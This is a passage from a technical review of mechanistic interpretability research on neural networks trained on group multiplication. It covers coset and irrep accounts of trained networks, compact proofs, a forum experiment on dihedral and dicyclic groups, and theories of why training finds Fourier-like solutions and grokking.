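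A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because the idealised network must be so close to the real one that even the worst combination of errors cannot change the answer. A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or the person who translated it into a program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for cosets may make such assumptions. The zeros did draw attention to the 45 networks that deviate, all of which would have passed the older tests of irrep sparsity and coset concentration.

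### Compact proofs beyond group tasks

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. Such proofs are hard to scale, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies the need to write each one by hand as the main bottleneck. The paper tries to remove this bottleneck with crosscoders, which describe the activations of many layers at once as sums of learned features. It shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof in principle and tests parts of the method on small language models that write children's stories. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for a whole model. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of a neuron's total input from features.

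Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically behave. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, goes further, considering provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It regards the compact proofs as a starting point for alternatives and has published a draft of such an estimate for the same transformer that picks the largest number.

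## Detecting cosets in an embedding: geometry, probes and controls

An embedding maps each group element to a point, so one can check whether the members of a coset lie close together. Whether they do depends on whether the subgroup is normal and on which irreps the embedding uses. An embedding uses an irrep if at least one of its coordinates, as a function on the group, has a non-zero Fourier component at that irrep.

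### Normal subgroups

Let N be a normal subgroup. The embedding maps each coset of N to a single point exactly when every irrep ρ it uses is trivial on N, meaning ρ(n) is the identity matrix for every n in N.

If ρ(n) is the identity matrix, then ρ(gn) = ρ(g)ρ(n) = ρ(g), so g and gn have the same matrix entries and the same point.

For the converse, let P be the average of the matrices ρ(n) over all n in N. P projects onto the vectors that every element of N fixes. Because N is normal, each ρ(g) maps these vectors among themselves. Since ρ is irreducible, they make up either the whole space or only the zero vector, so P is the identity if ρ is trivial on N and zero otherwise. Replacing each point of the embedding with the average over its coset multiplies each ρ(g) by P, which keeps the irreps that are trivial on N and deletes the others. If the members of each coset already share a point,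 averaging changes nothing, so the embedding contains only irreps that are trivial on N.

By the same argument, once the constant part is removed, the share of the embedding's variance that lies between the cosets of N equals the share that belongs to irreps trivial on N.

S_4, the group of 24 permutations of four objects, has irreps of dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Four objects can form two pairs in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Permuting the objects also permutes these pairings, but the identity and the three double swaps, such as (1 2)(3 4), leave all three fixed. These four permutations form a normal subgroup V. The two-dimensional irrep depends only on how a permutation moves the pairings, so it groups the 24 permutations into six cosets of V, with four members each. The sign irrep is also trivial on V. A network therefore needs a three-dimensional irrep to distinguish the members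 of a coset. If its embeddings used only the one- and two-dimensional irreps, it could find the coset of the product but would have to guess among the four members, so its accuracy could not exceed 25%.

Adding that irrep can hide the clusters. If an embedding consists of all the matrix entries of a d-dimensional irrep, the squared distance between g and h is 2d minus twice the character of g⁻¹h. The table gives these distances for the two-dimensional irrep, the three-dimensional standard irrep, and an embedding that contains both.

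| Type of g⁻¹h | Number of such h | Two-dimensional irrep | Standard irrep | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double swap (same coset of V) | 3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Swap | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Three-cycle | 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Four-cycle | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

In the combined embedding, a permutation is no closer to the other members of its coset than to the six permutations one swap away. Projecting onto the two-dimensional irrep still recovers the coset clusters exactly. If the standard irrep had slightly more weight, a permutation's nearest neighbours would all lie in other cosets.

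### Subgroups that are not normal

When a subgroup H is not normal, the projection P can have any rank from 0 to d, so cosets may appear along some directions of an irrep and not others. If H fixes a vector v, then ρ(g)v is constant on each left coset gH, as it is for the vectors of a ρ-set.

The standard irrep of S_4 acts on a tetrahedron by permuting its four corners. Let H be the six permutations that fix object 4. The only vectors that all six leave in place are the multiples of one corner. The matrix entries of the irrep span nine dimensions. In the three that record where that corner goes, the 24 permutations collapse to four points, each containing the six permutations of one left coset of H. In all nine dimensions, the 24 points are distinct. The left cosets of another object's stabiliser need a different projection, and so do right cosets. If all nine entries are scaled equally,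 the left cosets of H account for a third of the variance.

A scatter plot of the embedding would not show the corners of the tetrahedron and the icosahedron that Wu and colleagues recovered from their networks for S_4 and A_5, because the corners are not group elements. A neuron's response to the left input x, bᵀρ(x)a, is the height of the corner ρ(x⁻¹)b in the direction a. A tetrahedron has four corners, so the neuron's 24 responses take at most four values, one for each right coset of the subgroup that fixes b. The 60 elements of A_5 rotate the icosahedron, and five of them fix a given corner, so a neuron's responses can take up to twelve values, one for each right coset of five elements. Because the icosahedron's corners come in opposite pairs, these values come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign.

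### Nine neurons of a sparse network

In an ordinary network, the directions that show cosets don't have to line up with individual entries of the embedding, because the next linear layer can undo any rotation, but training can make them line up. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, placed a network's neurons in a plane and penalised each weight in proportion to its size and the length of its connection. They also let neurons in the same layer swap places when this shortened the connections. An MLP trained this way on S_4 reached 100% accuracy with only nine active embedding neurons.

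One of the nine neurons gives 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. After rescaling, the other eight are close to 1, −1 or 0 on every permutation, and Liu and colleagues match them to subgroups or cosets. For example, one neuron is 1 on four permutations and −1 on another four. Each set of four is closed under multiplication by a certain four-cycle, so it is a coset of the subgroup that this four-cycle generates.

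In the main text, Liu and colleagues say that nine active neurons agree exactly with the irrep account, because S_4 has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices. Their appendix contradicts this. There they looked for the linear map from the nine entries of the tetrahedral matrices that best reproduces the embedding. The best map left 56% of the embedding's squared size unexplained, and 100 random starts gave the same result.

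They conclude that some nonlinearity is involved. But every function on a group is a linear combination of the matrix entries of its irreps, so the 56% is just the part of the embedding outside the standard irrep. The 44% inside it is hardly more than the 37.5% expected from a random embedding. The sign neuron contributes nothing to that 44%. Neither does the neuron built on the four-cycle, because the four-cycle's matrix in the standard irrep fixes no non-zero vector. That neuron must use other irreps, including the second three-dimensional one, which describes S_4 as the rotations of a cube.

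The network combines several irreps, but sparsity alone doesn't explain why. Liu and colleagues also suspect that it does so because no single faithful representation would be as sparse. They estimate the effective number of non-zero entries at about 80 for the learned embedding and at 108 to 153 for three versions of the tetrahedral matrices. But if the tetrahedron is placed inside a cube, with its corners at four of the cube's corners, each matrix has three non-zero entries, all 1 or −1, and the count is 72, lower than the embedding's.

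This result comes from one network for one small group, and the training penalty favors zeros. A function that is 1 on one coset, −1 on another and 0 elsewhere incurs only a small penalty, so the neat values are partly due to the training method.

### What each measurement can miss

Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, but when several directions have equal variance, its choice of axes among them is arbitrary. This happens with the nine matrix entries of the tetrahedral irrep, so the first two components may mix the cosets of all four stabilisers. The same problem occurs in the torus-shaped groups of neurons that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks trained on modular addition. The first four components there each explain about 25% of the variance, so a plot of any two need not show either input's circle.

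They first sorted the neurons by frequency to avoid mixing different irreps. They also used persistent homology, a method that counts the holes in a cloud of points at different scales. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. The method classified some sets of logits as discs, but in every case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

By the formula above, measuring how much of the embedding's variance belongs to each irrep (its energy in that irrep) is enough to determine whether the embedding is constant on the cosets of a normal subgroup. For other subgroups, this measurement is weak evidence, because a function can lie entirely in one irrep without being constant on cosets, so Stander and colleagues needed a separate score.

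Comparing distances within and between cosets requires the right baseline. Even a random function in the standard irrep of S_5 has on average a quarter of its variance between the five cosets of a point's stabiliser. For 120 random points divided into five sets of 24, the share would be about 3%. The irrep alone explains this difference, so it isn't evidence of a further preference for cosets. A fairer comparison would use random embeddings with the same energy in each irrep.

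A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. In the S_5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, each permutation's embedding has 256 entries. Fitting arbitrary labels to the 120 permutations means solving 120 linear equations in 257 unknowns (256 weights and an offset). If the points are in general position, these equations have a solution. The probe can therefore perfectly separate the six cosets of F_20, or any random division of the permutations into six sets of twenty.

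Concentration on a few irreps reduces this freedom. If the 120 points lie exactly in the 16 dimensions of the standard irrep, a linear probe can achieve fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of the possible two-way splits. But trained weights always leave small components in other directions, and a probe can read them by using large weights. Two controls deal with this:

- The researcher runs the same probe on random partitions with the same set sizes as the cosets. If it does equally well on those, its success says nothing about cosets.
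- The researcher fits the probe on some of the group elements and tests it on the rest. For random points, accuracy on the held-out elements stays at chance.

A probe can also miss information that is present. The determinant of a standard matrix gives the permutation's parity, so an embedding made of these matrices determines parity. But no linear probe can read parity from it without error, because any weighted sum of the matrix entries averages zero over the even permutations and, separately, over the odd ones.

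A probe can pass both controls even if the network does not compute with cosets. The position to which a permutation sends object 3 is a linear function of the standard irrep's matrix entries, so a probe would pass on a network that multiplied full matrices and had no neuron constant on cosets.

### Two groups with the same character table

In June 2026, someone with a background in pure mathematics posted on a forum an experiment that used such controls to try to decide between irreps and cosets. It was the author's first project in mechanistic interpretability, it has had no formal peer review, and its main comparison covers only one pair of groups. The pair is well chosen, though, because the two groups have the same character table, so any difference between the trained networks must come from something that the characters do not determine.

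Both groups have 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The dicyclic group also contains 52 elements that multiply like rotations, but each of its other 52 elements squares to the half-turn, whereas each reflection in the dihedral group squares to the identity. The dihedral group therefore has 53 subgroups of order two, one for each reflection and one for the half-turn, and the dicyclic group has only one.

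Each group has four one-dimensional irreps and 25 two-dimensional ones. For the dihedral group, all 25 can be written with real matrices. For the dicyclic group, only 12 can. The other 13 are quaternionic, so their 2 × 2 matrices need complex entries, and the smallest real version uses 4 × 4 matrices.

The author first checked the measurements on addition modulo 113. Three irreps held 94% of the embedding's energy. Removing any one of them raised the test loss by 9 to 17, while removing any other irrep raised it by at most 0.05, so high energy identified the irreps this network used.

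The main runs used a one-layer transformer of width 64, trained on 40% of the table for 80,000 epochs, with 138 random starts for each group. The author compared the trained networks on the 105 starts from which the networks for both groups generalised, and repeated the comparison with a one-hidden-layer MLP and 31 starts for each group.

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
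| Median epoch of generalisation, transformers | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Approximate epoch of generalisation, MLPs | 5,700 | 15,800 |
| Matrix-against-trace gap, transformers | 0.063 | 0.038 |
| Matrix-against-trace gap, MLPs | 0.021 | 0.012 |

#### Learning times

Transformers took two to three times as long to learn the dicyclic group as the dihedral group. Of the 26 that failed on the dicyclic group, 17 never got beyond memorising, while all nine that failed on the dihedral group reached a test accuracy of at least 88%. With half the weight decay, transformers still generalised on the dihedral group but never on the dicyclic group.

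The author writes that neither account predicts this difference, since both describe finished networks. But the algebra suggests where to look for the cause. The identity and the half-turn form a normal subgroup in both groups. The four one-dimensional irreps and 12 of the two-dimensional ones are trivial on it. A network that used only these irreps would place each element and its product with the half-turn at the same point, so it could answer at most half the table correctly. To generalise, it has to learn at least one of the other 13 irreps, which are real for the dihedral group and quaternionic for the dicyclic group.

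The training records fit this explanation. In 94 of the 105 dicyclic runs, energy concentrated in the quaternionic irreps no earlier than in the real two-dimensional ones, typically about 10,500 epochs later and close to the point of generalisation. The delay may occur because quaternionic irreps need more dimensions. The images of a single vector under a real two-dimensional irrep stay in a plane, but under the real form of a quaternionic irrep they span four dimensions. When the network was four times as wide, the two groups generalised at about the same time, but with only four runs for each group, this is a hint at most.

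#### The coset probe

A linear probe on the transformer's internal vectors often reached 100% accuracy at predicting which coset of a normal subgroup contains the product xy. The controls were random partitions and a reference built from only the four or five irreps that held about 80% of the embedding's energy. If the probe did better than this reference, the network would contain coset information beyond its main irreps.

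It did not do better. Averaged over the seven proper normal subgroups (excluding the trivial one), the excess was at or below zero for both groups. In the MLPs, the excess for the dihedral group was 0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero. The author concludes that this rules out any advantage for the coset account.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test was very unlikely to give any other result. For a normal subgroup N, information about cosets is carried by the irreps that are trivial on N, so a probe can identify the cosets without error only if the vectors contain such irreps. The excess could be positive only if this information were in irreps with too little energy to be included in the reference.

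The coset account predicts an excess of zero for a network that computes with cosets alone. In the S_5 networks that Wu and colleagues examined, each neuron is constant on cosets and belongs to a single irrep, so it contains nothing outside that irrep. The coset account concerns which functions the neurons use within an irrep, and the comparison with the reference does not test this.

Another problem is that the author probed only normal subgroups, which excluded the 52 reflection subgroups of order two. The two groups differ most in their subgroups of that order, and this difference should have made the comparison informative about cosets. A better test would measure whether each neuron's response is constant on the cosets of any subgroup, as Stander and colleagues did for S_5.

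The author considered ablating all functions on the group that have no component constant on the cosets of a normal subgroup. These functions span 48 of the 104 dimensions. At width 64, the directions the probes used to separate the cosets spanned the whole space, so there was nothing outside them to remove. A network of width 256 is wide enough for this ablation, but the result would again concern only normal subgroups.

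#### The matrix-against-trace gap

The last measurement is the extra share of variance in the logits explained by a fit that uses the full irrep matrices, compared with one that uses only their traces. This extra share was larger for the dihedral group in 70 of the 105 random starts of the transformer and 25 of the 31 starts of the MLP. The author's reasoning had suggested the opposite, because a quaternionic irrep needs more independent numbers, and the post does not explain why the dihedral group came out higher.

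The difference is statistically significant but small. It stays significant without the five dihedral networks that have the largest gaps, but not without the top ten. The fits may also miss much of what the logits contain. On addition modulo 113, the same method explained only about 55% of the variance, although 98% of the variance depended on x + y − z alone. Most of the remaining variance was at multiples of the frequencies already in use.

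The coset account does give a reason to predict a difference between real and quaternionic irreps, although the post says it does not. In a real two-dimensional irrep of the dihedral group, every reflection fixes every vector on a line, so neurons can be constant on the cosets of a reflection subgroup. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the identity fixes any non-zero vector, so neurons cannot be constant on cosets. This difference does not explain the direction of the gap.

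### The conjecture that every group yields coset circuits

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group's multiplication use coset circuits or, more generally, approximate coset circuits. In a non-cyclic group, an approximate coset would be a set of elements that lie close together on a Cayley graph. This graph has a point for every group element and connects two points when multiplying one by a chosen element gives the other.

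Their argument combines their own results on cyclic groups with those of Stander and colleagues on permutation groups. They regard these as two extremes, since a cyclic group of prime order has the least structure and every finite group is a subgroup of some permutation group. They call the lack of tests on groups in between a core limitation. The argument from extremes is weak, because a network trained on a small group is trained only on that group's table, which contains no information about the larger permutation group.

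McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, report that networks trained on elementary p-groups learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem. A simple example is the group of pairs of numbers, with each entry added separately modulo a prime p. A wave on this group has the form cos(2π(f₁x₁ + f₂x₂)/p), and it takes the same value on all pairs with the same f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ modulo p. These pairs form a coset with p members. Because every wave is constant on exact cosets, we cannot separate evidence for cosets from evidence for irreps on these groups.

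Dihedral groups are more informative because they are not commutative. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that MLPs and transformers learn the same procedure for multiplying in these groups. Single neurons are active on cosets or approximate cosets. Each cluster of similar neurons corresponds to a Cayley graph and computes which class of elements the answer belongs to. The logits add up these partial answers, and the number of clusters needed grows only logarithmically. The paper presents this as a step towards proving that networks divide up multiplication this way for every group. An earlier workshop version by McCracken and colleagues covered only MLPs.

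The result supports the conjecture for one more family of groups, but dihedral groups are closely related to cyclic ones. Half of their elements are rotations, and none of their irreps has a dimension above two. Near-constancy on cosets is also easy to find in dihedral groups. The 52 reflection axes of a 52-sided polygon are about 3.5 degrees apart. If a neuron's response to x is aᵀρ(x)b, where ρ is a faithful two-dimensional irrep, then some axis lies within 1.8 degrees of the vector b, and reflection in that axis hardly moves b. The cosets of the two-element subgroup that reflection generates therefore explain at least 99.9% of the neuron's variance.

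By contrast, a neuron has the form aᵀρ(x)b only if its wave over the rotations has the same amplitude as its wave over the reflections. Evidence that trained neurons satisfy this condition, or that b lies exactly on an axis, would be more informative than evidence of approximate cosets.

The dicyclic group would be a harder test. A network that learns it must use at least one of its 13 quaternionic irreps. For 12 of these, neurons cannot be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. The remaining one is trivial on a normal subgroup of 13 elements, so its neurons are constant on the cosets of that subgroup. If a trained network relies on any of the other 12, the exact form of the coset account fails for those neurons. The conjecture would then depend on approximate cosets, and without a limit on their size it would be almost impossible to refute. The forum post shows that networks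 can learn this group, but it does not report which quaternionic irreps they used or how individual neurons behave.

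## Why training arrives at these solutions

A network could in principle solve any of these tasks by storing the table cell by cell. Networks that generalise end up with waves and irreps instead, and since 2023 theorists have tried to prove why. Most of the proofs concern a simplified MLP whose hidden neurons square their input instead of applying the ReLU:

logit(z | x, y) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) )²

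A squaring activation lets each neuron multiply exactly. It also makes each logit cubic in the weights, so doubling every weight multiplies every logit by eight, and much of the theory follows from this scaling.

### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights with which this network adds modulo n with 100% accuracy. Each neuron has one frequency f, and the phases of its two input waves add up to the phase of its output wave. With w = 2πf/n, the three functions are

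- l(x) = cos(wx + φ)
- r(y) = cos(wy + ψ)
- u(z) = cos(wz + φ + ψ).

Multiplying out u(z) · (l(x) + r(y))² gives ½ cos w(x+y−z), plus terms that still contain φ or ψ. If many neurons share the frequency and have independent random phases, these other terms average to zero. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) accordingly places the construction in the limit of infinite width. Summing over all frequencies separates the correct answer from the rest. Modulo 113 there are 56 frequencies, so the correct answer scores 28. Every wrong answer scores −1/4, because its 56 cosines nearly cancel.

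The construction also works for operations that relabel the two inputs, add them and relabel the sum. Gromov found that several optimisers reach approximately these weights, with and without regularisation. But many other weights also give the right answers, so the existence of this solution doesn't explain why training finds it.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain these solutions by looking for the network with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights. A network's margin on one input is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. Larger weights inflate the margin, so they divide it by the cube of the weights' norm to get the normalised margin. This quantity matters because, when regularisation is weak enough, the network with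 the lowest cross-entropy loss has close to the largest normalised margin.

For addition modulo a prime p, the theorem covers networks with squaring neurons, no biases and at least 4(p−1) hidden neurons, which is eight for each frequency. In every such network with the largest margin, each neuron's weights form three waves of the same frequency and size, with phases that add up as in Gromov's solution. Every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which studies arithmetic with some wrong labels, restates the theorem. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for other groups, with irreps in place of frequencies, provided that the irreps are real and the characters satisfy a certain inequality.

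The proof depends on an unusual norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, sums over the neurons and takes the cube root. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares instead. If we split a neuron into two identical ones that together do the same work, each needs weights about 79% as large, because 2 × 0.79³ is about 1. The sum of cubes stays the same, but the sum of squares rises by 26%. Ordinary weight decay therefore favours a few large neurons over many small ones, which may be one reason why many trained networks use only some of the frequencies.

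The theorem also says nothing about whether gradient descent reaches the largest margin, or how. That takes an analysis of training itself.

### Why a wave beats a table entry

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* and the later proof by He and colleagues for general groups share four authors and a starting point. While the weights are small, the network gives all candidates nearly equal probability. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that lowering the cross-entropy loss then amounts to raising the average margin, which compares the correct logit with the mean of all logits. For squaring neurons, the terms with l(x)² and r(y)² drop out, and each neuron contributes a multiple of

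S = Σ l(x) r(y) u(xy), summed over all pairs x and y,

where u has been shifted so that its values average zero. To a good approximation, each neuron then increases its own S independently of the others.

This sum, S, can be used to compare a wave with a table entry. Let l, r and u be vectors of n numbers, each with Euclidean length 1. A neuron that stores one cell has a single non-zero entry in each vector, and its S is just under 1. A neuron with three matching waves has S = √(n/2), which is about 7.5 for n = 113. The waves' entries are small, but their contributions to S are positive on average across the whole table.

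The cubic form also explains why a neuron settles on one frequency. If the neuron divides its weight equally between two frequencies, each wave shrinks to 71% of its size and contributes 0.71³, or 35%, of the full value, so the two together reach only 71%. Mixed products of different frequencies add nothing because they cancel over the table.

### How the phases lock

The modular-addition paper follows this process in time. Its theory assumes squaring neurons, a very small random start, the whole table as training data and gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). Both inputs use the same weights, so l and r are the same function. Within one neuron, let the input wave have size α and phase φ, and the output wave size β and phase ψ. The phases fit together when ψ = 2φ, and D = 2φ − ψ measures the misalignment. The rates of change are approximately

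- for α: 2n αβ cos D
- for β: n α² cos D
- for D: −n (4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The main text prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ give a plus.)

Under the last equation, D moves towards zero from either side unless it is exactly half a turn. Under the first two, the waves grow fastest when they are aligned and shrink when D exceeds a quarter turn. Together the three equations keep α²β sin D constant, so D approaches zero as the waves grow. If α and β start equal and D starts at a quarter turn, D falls to about half a degree before β has grown fourfold. The phases therefore lock while the weights are still small, which is when the approximation is valid.

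Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies, and each frequency follows its own copy of these equations. If all the waves start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. An aligned wave grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so one twice as large grows about four times as fast. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

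Different neurons end up with different frequencies and phases, and with enough neurons every frequency occurs and the phases spread around the circle. The sum of their outputs peaks at the correct answer, but it also has false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y because the inputs share their weights. He and colleagues give the same formula for networks with separate weights, but they observe independent phases in those networks, which would average the false peaks away.

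The experiments in the modular-addition paper used a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Replacing the ReLU after training with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power left accuracy at 100%, but replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of guessing. The trained network therefore relies on the even part of the ReLU. The square imitates this part, which gives some justification for studying networks that use the square in place of the ReLU.

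With the square activation, a few neurons that happen to start well aligned outgrow the rest and dominate the output, and training often becomes unstable. ReLU networks train reliably, but each neuron keeps to a single frequency only approximately. In the experiments, small waves also appeared at three and five times the main frequency in the input weights, and at two and three times in the output weights. The calculation for ReLU predicts that the push towards the r-th multiple weakens as 1/r².

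### From frequencies to irreps

He and colleagues extend the analysis to every finite group. Their network has separate weights for the left and right inputs, and they train it on the whole table in two stages. In the first stage, each neuron's l, r and u change direction but keep length 1, while a small fixed factor keeps the logits small. In the second, the directions stay fixed and the factor grows.

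For a general group, the Fourier transforms of l, r and u at an irrep of dimension d are matrices A, B and C. The sum S splits into one part for each irrep, proportional to d · tr(C\*BA), where C\* is the conjugate transpose of C. The argument against mixing two frequencies also applies within an irrep. If the three matrices spread their weight equally over k directions, the best possible value falls by a factor of √k, so a neuron does best when all three have rank one.

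To show that training reaches such a state, He and colleagues classify the points at which a neuron would stop changing. Training can end at points with negative S, or at points where the neuron has no nontrivial irrep left, only from starting weights that have probability zero under random initialization. The points where a neuron mixes several irreps or directions, and the remaining points with S = 0, are saddles, where some small change would increase S. The proof shows that training from a random start almost surely doesn't end at one. The only remaining possibility is a neuron of the form given earlier for squaring networks, with a single irrep and three vectors a, b and c that l, r and u share in pairs. For a cyclic group, this sharing reduces to the phase rule.

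The theorem does not imply that a neuron finds the best irrep. For a real irrep, the largest possible S is √(|G|/d). In S_5 this is 11.0 for the sign irrep and 5.5 for the standard one, compared with just under 1 for a neuron that stores a single cell. One-dimensional irreps therefore allow the largest S, but training on S_4 favors high-dimensional irreps, which suggests that the random initialization matters more than the largest possible S.

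For commutative groups, there is also a proof that every nontrivial irrep is equally likely to win, that the phases spread evenly, and that a wide enough network gives the correct answer for every pair. This proof excludes groups with a nontrivial irrep equal to its own conjugate, so it covers addition modulo an odd number but not an even one. In the second stage, if all neurons grow by the same factor, that factor increases logarithmically with time, and the loss falls below any small ε after a time proportional to |G|/ε. The second-stage theorem assumes that the network already ranks the correct answer first for every pair, which only experiments support for noncommutative groups.

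### Where the proofs stop

The result that each neuron settles on one irrep holds for the approximate loss, in the limit of infinite time. He et al. show that training on the true loss stays close to this idealised path for any fixed length of time if the factor is small enough, but not that it stays close forever. Ordinary training also changes directions and sizes together, so the logits may become large before every neuron has settled.

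A bigger gap is that the network is trained on the whole table, so a network that stored every cell would score just as well. The theorem explains why the weights take the form of irreps, but it doesn't prove that such weights generalise, though it is natural to expect them to. He and colleagues list the case with separate training and test data, including grokking, among the open problems.

The theory also doesn't explain the cosets. Within one irrep, S has the same value for any unit vectors a, b and c, so long as l, r and u share them in the right way. Constancy on cosets depends on the vectors of a ρ-set, but nothing in the first stage favours them. Something that the idealised training leaves out, such as the ReLU, weight decay or the limited number of neurons, must select them.

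*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines which statistics of the training set drive the main part of the weight changes in a two-layer network with trainable embeddings. The network is trained on modular addition with some randomly corrupted labels.

### The delay before generalisation

A network trained on only part of the table can fit its training data without learning the rule. The sum S gives a rough idea of why the share of the table matters. If a network trains on a random fraction q of the cells, a wave's contribution falls to about q√(n/2), while a neuron that stores one training cell still contributes almost 1. For n = 113, a wave contributes about 2.3 at 30% of the table, and the two contributions are equal at about 13%. That figure isn't a threshold, because a memorising network can use one neuron for many cells, but the estimate shows how a smaller share reduces the advantage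 of waves over memorisation. Power and colleagues found the longest delays before generalisation close to the smallest share that still allowed it.

The modular-addition paper examines the delay in an experiment modulo 23, with 75% of the table as training data and strong weight decay. It divides training into three periods.

1. In the first 2,200 steps or so, the network memorises. It starts with pairs for which both (x, y) and (y, x) are in the training set, and at first gets the remaining training pairs wrong. Test accuracy reaches about 70%, but only because the shared weights make the network treat (x, y) and (y, x) alike. On pairs missing in both orders, it fails completely. Each neuron already has a leading frequency, with noise at the others.
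2. Until about step 10,000, the leading frequencies keep growing while weight decay removes the others, and test loss drops sharply.
3. After that, the training loss has almost no gradient left. Weight decay alone slowly removes the remaining noise, and test accuracy approaches 100%.

Events happened in the same order as Nanda and colleagues saw modulo 113, but there the weights shrank while the circles formed, whereas modulo 23 their norm kept growing through the second period. A falling total norm therefore doesn't explain why a network generalises. The removal of the other frequencies is a better candidate, but the evidence for it is observational because the paper's theorems assume training on the whole table.

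Weight decay may not be necessary. Gromov reports that networks with squaring activations grok without regularisation if they train for long enough on a large enough share of the table. Regularisation and adaptive optimisers (which adjust the step size for each weight) speed up grokking and reduce the data it needs. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but they used a transformer with ReLU neurons.

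Other explanations put the delay elsewhere:

- In the lazy-to-rich account, the network first fits the data with its random initial features almost unchanged, and only later learns new ones.
- The circuit-efficiency account compares costs. Memorising takes more weight with every additional example, while the general rule has a fixed cost, so weight decay favours the rule once the training set is large enough.
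- *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) treats the change as an abrupt transition like the freezing of water, and applies this idea to a squaring network like Gromov's.
- The slingshot account, which *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* lists among the attempts to explain grokking in transformers, points to repeated instabilities that adaptive optimisers cause late in training.

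Several of these accounts are compatible. In the modulo 23 case, the first period of training could be the lazy one, and the more efficient solution could take over in the second. The slingshot account is harder to generalise because grokking also occurs with a method that uses no gradient-based optimiser.

### What comes from the task

That method is Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine, whose feature matrix develops a similar Fourier structure. It fits the training data exactly each time it reweights the inputs, so the training error is zero from the first round. But accuracy on the held-out cells stays near zero for several rounds, then rises quickly to 100%.

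The kernel machine has no attention, ReLUs or backpropagation, so these can't be the source of the Fourier structure. A more likely source is the symmetry of the table. Adding 1 to every x and to every answer leaves the table for modular addition unchanged. This shift turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so nothing in this symmetry would lead a learner that treats all symbols alike to mix frequencies. For other groups, irreps play the role of frequencies. He and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to recover the group's Fourier transform.

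Symmetry explains why frequencies and irreps are the natural units, but not how a learner divides them up. The kernel machine needs no single-frequency neurons, and a random circulant matrix, which gives every frequency a random weight, is enough to speed up learning. Each neuron concentrates on one irrep because of competition between cubic terms, which is a property of the network. Similar frequencies in two different models are therefore weak evidence that they use the same algorithm.

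Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied what happens when a designer imposes the symmetry. For modular addition, the requirement is that shifting both inputs by g shifts the answer by 2g. A layer that always satisfies such a rule is called equivariant. In an attention layer, each head has one matrix that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. Ông and Bökman prove that the layer is equivariant only if every shift turns each head's pair of matrices into the pair of some head in the same layer, possibly itself. (Heads with identical attention matrices count as one, and heads that cancel each other don't count.)

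For three heads and the cyclic group of six elements, this rule still allows 33 arrangements of the heads. A designer has to pick one before training, and each covers only one of many separate families of equivariant layers. A network with built-in symmetry can therefore represent fewer equivariant functions than an unconstrained network with the same number and size of heads, so imposing the correct symmetry also excludes some correct solutions. Multiplying the number of heads by the order of the group would cover all the families, but it would make the network much larger.

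Ông and Bökman also trained an attention layer on addition modulo 24 in a way that encouraged equivariance, without fixing the arrangement of heads in advance. Twelve heads formed a ring in which shifting the inputs moves each head's attention matrix to the position of another. Since the 24 shifts act on only 12 positions, a shift by 12 must return every head to itself, at least approximately. These heads therefore correspond to the twelve cosets of {0, 12}, though a single head need not be constant on a coset.

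## Longer products and language models

The networks described so far multiply two elements, and a few thousand examples cover the whole table of products. In a harder version of the task, a network multiplies a sequence of elements. Mathematicians call this the group's word problem, where a "word" is a sequence of any length. For addition modulo 2, the task is like tracking a light switch, where 1 flips the switch, 0 leaves it alone and the product is its final position. For S_5, the network reads a long list of swaps among five balls and has to say where each ball ends up.

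Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use the word problem as a model of state tracking, which means following a situation as it changes step by step. Tracking the values of variables as a program swaps them is the same problem, as is tracking coins as people trade them in a story. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) gives another example, phrases like "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation roughly permutes the people it could refer to.

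There are about 6 × 10²⁰ sequences of ten permutations from S_5, too many for a network to memorise or a researcher to test exhaustively.

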